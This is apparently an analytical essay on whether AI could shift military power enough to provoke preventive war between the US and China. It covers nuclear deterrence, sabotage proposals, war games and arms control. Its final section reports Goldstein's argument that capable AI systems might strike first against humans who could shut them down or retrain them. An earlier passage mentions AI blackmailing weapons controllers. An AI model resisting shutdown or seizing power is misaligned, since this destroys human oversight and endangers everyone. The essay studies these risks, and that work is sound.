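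To destroy all of a country's hidden weapons, an attacker would need an extremely high chance of destroying each one. Suppose a country has 100 separately hidden weapons, and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each weapon.

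AI could still reduce the number of weapons that would survive an attack. Fearon expects the threatened state to respond by hiding its weapons better or building more, which could be expensive and dangerous. Even then, he thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

He is even more doubtful about a perfect missile defence. Attackers can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. They could also avoid using missiles by smuggling small bombs into the country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. AI might help to detect such weapons, but the defender would need to find nearly all of them.

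A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons could disable the weapons without the attacker having to find each one. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary. An attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Some orders must travel by radio, but he thinks states could protect them by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

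The discoveries of December 2026 weaken part of this answer, because encryption that experts had trusted turned out to have flaws. They do not affect properly used tables of random codes, whose security does not depend on a hard mathematical problem. Fearon's answer therefore still holds if governments have taken the precautions he recommends before an attacker finds a flaw. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he thinks this ability is fanciful.

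### Economic growth and conventional war

AI might shift power through economic growth, without any special weapon. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there would be at least an even chance of technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years. Fearon replies that even enormous growth would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, as the security of North Korea shows.

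Faster economic growth would also shift power over years rather than all at once. Suppose two economies are the same size, and AI lets one grow by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 4 per cent. The faster one's share of their combined output rises from 50 to about 54 per cent in the first year and 67 per cent after five. That shift in power would be extremely fast by historical standards, but the slower state would have some time to adopt the same technology.

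Nuclear weapons give less protection to states without them, and to territory that a nuclear power may not be willing to risk its cities to defend. Fearon accepts that AI could matter a great deal in these cases. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If one side could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications, it could gain a large but brief conventional advantage. He does not know whether this is realistic.

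He guesses that AI will usually favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Widespread hacking might also discourage attacks by making every government less sure that its own systems will work. Neither effect would help much in the first months if only one side had the technology.

The risk of escalation may still make such an advantage less important. Suppose AI would raise a state's chance of taking an island from 40 to 55 per cent, in a war expected to destroy a tenth of what is at stake. This 15-point rise exceeds the 11-point threshold for very patient states. If the war also carried a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange that would do damage worth ten times the island's value, the expected losses from the war would rise to 60 per cent of that value. No shift in power would then be large enough to rule out every peaceful deal.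 But the original threshold would apply if both governments were confident that the war would stay conventional.

### How far Fearon's argument reaches

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They mention a comparison between people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power and gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The objection is a fair reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. But it does not show how to get around those countermeasures, and it would apply equally to almost any claim about what a superintelligence could or could not do.

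His case is more persuasive for AI that speeds up familiar kinds of research and engineering. New sensors, missiles and defences would take years to build, giving a rival time to adapt. Its main weakness is that a cyber breakthrough could arrive before the rival has protected its systems. Even then, the attacker would need to know that the breakthrough worked against every important system, and could not test this without risking discovery.

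Fearon expects AGI to threaten security mainly by making it easier for small groups to build biological and chemical weapons, and by making propaganda more effective. These dangers would not necessarily strengthen one state against another. They might make both the United States and China more vulnerable, which would give the two states a common interest in controlling the technology, although its many civilian uses would make it difficult to control.

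## Whether an AI lead could provoke a preventive attack

A government that believes AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent might attack a rival's AI programme while it can, even though Fearon may be right that AI cannot do this. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other could lead to nuclear war.

### How the AI race compares with earlier shifts

The table compares the race between the United States and China with the earlier cases on the features that theory and history suggest matter.

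| Feature | Earlier cases | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Serious but limited, such as a first bomb | Disputed: anything from slight to decisive |
| Speed | Years of work, with most of the effect at the end | New models within months, military use probably over years |
| Permanence | Usually lasting | Brief if rivals catch up, lasting if AI speeds up its own development |
| Visibility | Good for railways, mixed for nuclear programmes | Good for data centres, poor for algorithms |
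| Negotiability | Good for missiles and ports, poor for economic growth | Possible for chips, poor for knowledge |
| Cost of attacking | Low against Syria, very high against the Soviet Union | Very high for missile strikes, perhaps low for covert sabotage |
| Alternatives | Allies, rearmament, negotiation | Espionage, imitation, buying chips, nuclear deterrence |

An open attack looks unlikely on this comparison. Governments that attacked nuclear programmes mostly thought they could contain the response, and neither the United States nor China could be confident of containing the other's. The closest precedents are American restraint towards the Soviet Union after 1945 and Soviet restraint towards China in 1969. The state behind in AI also has better alternatives to attacking than Japan had in 1904, because copying a model is much faster than building a fleet.

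The potential size of the power shift is the least reassuring feature of an AI lead. American officials in 1950 could estimate how many Soviet bombs would reach their cities, but nobody can estimate with similar confidence what a superintelligent AI would make possible. A government may therefore fear losing its independence altogether.

Covert sabotage is also much easier to contemplate than a missile strike. Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. States have attacked most of the equivalent targets in nuclear programmes. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them, and no war followed.

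A short delay could matter more in an AI race than it did in Iran. If China's models are three or four months behind, sabotage that stopped American progress for that long would close the gap. But China would have to disrupt several American companies at once, and Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American industry make it hard to cripple.

### Whether belief in a coming lead is enough

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in another chapter that a state might attack if it thought a rival was close to having an AI that could disable its nuclear weapons or mount an unstoppable cyberattack. He writes that the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if the state had incomplete information. Brundage calls this "preemptive" war, but in Levy's terms it would be preventive.

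He considers the Cold War a poor guide. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI might transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. However, fear of the consequences was enough to dissuade the United States from preventive war in the early 1950s, before most of those ideas and contacts existed.

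Mueller agrees that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can really do, but he thinks a frightening belief is only a motive for war, and that deterrence must also fail before war breaks out. War is rare even though hostility between states is common, so he sees little reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He takes that possibility seriously, suggesting that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

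Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a state might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

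Whether these considerations favour an attack depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose China's leaders see a 30 per cent chance that a decisive AI advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it to overthrow them. Their risk of being overthrown this way is 6 per cent. Suppose also that attacking American AI would carry a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war, which they consider as bad as being overthrown. If the attack were certain to succeed, it would be safer than waiting. If it had only an even chance of success, it would reduce the risk of overthrow to 3 per cent but add the 4 per cent risk of nuclear war. The total would be about 7 per cent, so waiting would be safer.

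RAND's main assessment, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), also finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It examines three ways in which pressure for preventive war might arise, and concludes that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

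The state with the monopoly might attack even though it has the least to fear at the time, because its advantage is about to shrink and it would know from experience what the technology could do. It might also have better means of attack than the states behind it. This conclusion fits Schub's finding about very unequal rivals. The main evidence against it is that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and let it end.

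If belief in powerful AI creates the motive for a preventive attack, warning governments about such AI could make an attack more likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concludes from RAND's work that policymakers need to understand what may be coming, but that understanding it better may make them more tempted to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations. Companies seeking investment have strong reasons to raise them.

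Rivals may also treat a company's progress as its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American laboratory could therefore alarm China even if its work were not part of a military project.

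### A fast, open advance or a long, uncertain one

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and in 2025 she expected it to last another 15 to 30 years. During that time, governments would have to guess what their rivals could do and how those rivals would react to a threat. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

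Kreps therefore favours faster progress, provided it is visible. She would not require companies to publish their models, but thinks governments and competitors should be able to follow published test results and estimates of the computing power in use. AGI itself could later reduce misunderstandings, for example by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade. She recognises that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that does not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests that states could open up in small steps that others can verify.

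Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies in a close race have less time to make their systems safe. He notes that external testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. The same competition gives companies and governments reasons to hide their progress, so the fast advance Kreps discusses might not happen openly.

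Her argument also applies mainly to wars that begin because governments misread each other. In a commitment problem, governments may read the situation correctly and still fight. If an advance were open, the slower state would know how far it would fall behind and how long it had left to act. A fast advance would leave less time to compensate that state. Openness should make an attack less likely if the real shift in power is smaller than rivals fear, as Fearon expects, but it could make an attack more likely if the shift is larger.

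### What players did in war games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to "radically transformative AI". The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Typically, four teams play governments and technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

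Players usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, with each country's companies joining its government. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Earlier in the games, players who used force did so mostly over Taiwan. Teams stole each other's models or algorithms in nearly every game, and they often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, leaving no single winner.

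After four years of running the games, the facilitators were much more worried that fears about AI could lead to direct military conflict. They had also come to think that a good outcome depended on an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Players found such agreements hard to reach and often cheated on them.

The games provide limited evidence about real governments. The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, whom an independent expert questioned in a structured way. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Because the rules assume that transformative AI is coming, the games cannot show whether real leaders would believe in it soon enough to attack. Players also face no real danger of nuclear war.

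RAND's exercises are closer to a government meeting. Girven says that each lasts two hours and is meant to prepare decision-makers rather than predict events. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario in which participants advise the American president while a simulated national security adviser chairs the meeting. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

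Over six runs, participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, and were more willing to consider measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity preferred to reach an understanding with China, even if the United States gave up some of its lead.

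Both sets of exercises support Mueller's emphasis on belief. In Intelligence Rising, players believed AI would be transformative because the rules made it so, and they often fought. In RAND's scenario, participants had to judge a company's claim and an intelligence report for themselves, and they disagreed. Many wanted the government to be able to test such claims quickly.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

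In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state considering a bid for AI dominance would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, so none would make the attempt. The sabotage would begin with espionage and covert interference, and could go as far as bombing data centres.

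The proposal resembles Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of attack deters a state from arming, and it likewise depends on rivals being able to see what the state is doing. Everyone would recognise a nuclear launch, but no equally clear event marks the start of a bid for AI dominance. A large training run could be meant for a commercial product, and the decisive advance might be an algorithm the state keeps secret.

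Mistaken attacks are more likely when states have little to lose from sabotage and cannot see clearly what their rivals are doing. In the earlier example of secret arming, the rival attacked if its suspicion exceeded 25 per cent. If it expected to lose only a tenth as much from sabotage as from that attack, a suspicion of 2.5 per cent would be enough. At that level of suspicion, 39 out of 40 attacks made without proof would hit a state that was not seeking dominance, and some of those states would retaliate.

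Experts also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that it would in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). If it did work, it might be hard to deter, even with a threat to retaliate in kind. As Mueller notes, a state that is losing the race may welcome damage to both programmes, because its rival has more to lose.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the proposal compelling but objects to relying on threats of preventive war, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race as a series of games to work out what each side would most likely do. When Root added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals, the model showed that these dangers could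 create conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of AI.

### Making restraint credible

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use its AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They claim that rivals may fear AI will make it possible to overthrow a nuclear power, but they don't claim that it will.

A promise of restraint faces an extreme form of the usual commitment problem. States often make promises credible by accepting a penalty for breaking them, such as damage to their reputation. But if breaking the promise would bring lasting dominance over every rival, almost any penalty would be too small to deter it. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. By then, other states might no longer be able to impose the penalty. American voters might not impose one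 either, since the president would have broken a promise to an adversary.

Intentions can also change. Even if China believed that the current American government didn't want such dominance, it might worry that the next government would, or that the prospect of so much power would change what American leaders want.

Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the government to launch an attack that threatens a rival's survival, even if it wanted to. Some could begin now. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and the government could change who may use the most powerful systems and how it authorises war. Other measures depend on technology that does not yet exist, such as AI capabilities that degrade automatically.

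Even imperfect restraint could be useful, because rivals are uncertain about much else. In the example above, China's leaders saw a 6 per cent risk of being overthrown. If American measures halved the chance that the United States would misuse a decisive advantage, from 40 to 20 per cent, that risk would fall to 3 per cent. An attack with a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war would then be a mistake even if it were certain to succeed. The measures might not need to be permanent if China expected to catch up in a few years.

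By showing restraint, the United States would give up some freedom to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a war with a nuclear power justifies this loss, and that the United States sometimes made the same choice in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for racing instead, because a large American lead would leave time for safety work and let Washington negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this argument assumes China would not attack while the lead was growing.

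They also doubt that China is racing at all. Its public statements and behaviour do not suggest an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has itself allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. But if American leaders keep describing a race, China may feel forced to join one. The United States could then help create the threat it was preparing for, much as Germany's 1913 army increase encouraged the Russian programme that Germany feared.

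AI might eventually ease the problem. Rendall and colleagues note suggestions that advanced systems could help monitor arms agreements or let states make commitments they could not break. Unbreakable commitments would remove the main cause of war in Fearon's and Powell's models. But states would need the advanced AI first, so this help would probably come too late for the shift in power caused by developing it.

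### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to discourage a preventive attack by how they change the attacker's calculation. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A country can defend its data centres, conceal important sites and keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. Most of the spending comes at the start, and security measures may slow the country's own AI progress. An attacker can also look for unprotected targets, and may try a cheap cyberattack even if it is unlikely to succeed.

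The prospect of retaliation makes an attack less attractive. A threat to retaliate is credible against a missile strike on American or Chinese territory, but much less credible against a small act of sabotage, which few people would expect to lead to a major war. A country also has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate, so threats do little to deter a state that expects its sabotage to look like an accident.

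Reassurance makes attacking less tempting by making peace look better. The United States and China could develop some AI jointly, exchange technology or be more open about their plans. Either could also leave its own AI industry vulnerable, so that the other could punish it for trying to exploit a lead. Mueller thinks such incentives work best if the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well, because then neither side has to trust a promise about the distant future.

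These approaches can interfere with each other. A country cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may help the rival attack, and preparing to retaliate can look like preparing to strike first. Mueller therefore favours measures with few of these drawbacks, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this into a plan for the United States to get through the transition to AGI safely whether or not it arrives first. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The plan doesn't require an agreement with China. It also addresses the cause of preventive war directly, because a state confident it can survive its rival's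 lead has less reason to attack. But the plan would reassure the leading state's rivals only if they could also survive its lead.

### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

States could instead bargain over the source of the shift, as the great powers did over battleships in 1922. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this will rarely work for AI. Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, so a state could hide a military project inside a commercial one. AI is also becoming part of so many weapons and industries that a thorough inspection would reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

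States can accept nuclear inspections because an inspector at a power station learns little about their tanks or aircraft. But to check what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe expect most states to consider such access more dangerous than having no agreement.

Brundage is more hopeful because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count chips and monitor data centres without reading any algorithms. States can also divide computing power in almost any proportion, so it is the part of AI most suitable for the kind of bargain Chadefaux describes. But Brundage acknowledges that it is difficult to verify who controls a data centre and what it is being used for. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let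 developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run, so a limit on chips would gradually lose its effect.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might run military AI on separate networks and special hardware, or add technical markers that inspectors could check. There is a precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the superpowers launched satellites and nuclear missiles in similar ways, but they later moved the missiles into underground silos, which made the two easier for outsiders to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

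This could make AI-guided weapons easier to count and limit. It would do less to prevent an attack driven by fear of superintelligence, because the system a rival feared most might be a general model in a commercial laboratory, not labeled as military. Vaynman and Volpe are less concerned about this case because they expect the major powers to reach each important stage of AI at nearly the same time. If they are right, no major power will have much of a lead for a rival to prevent.

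### When the rising party is the AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans, as the declining party, and AI systems with roughly human abilities, as the rising one. Humans can shut down or retrain an AI system today, but may not be able to once it is more capable. An AI's promise not to exploit its later strength might therefore not be credible, which would give humans a reason to act early. An AI that foresaw this might act first, even if both sides would rather cooperate. Goldstein also expects the two sides to misjudge each other, because people find it hard to measure AI systems' abilities or understand their reasoning. He suggests measuring those abilities better, limiting how much AI systems can improve and giving them a part in democratic institutions.

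The argument assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human ones and be able to act together to pursue them, which is still disputed. If they do, humans have an option that most declining states lack, because they build the rising party and could stop making it stronger. But no single government or company controls all AI development. A state that stopped might protect itself from its own AI but fall behind a rival that continued. Fear of losing power to another state could therefore keep humans from preventing a shift in power to AI.
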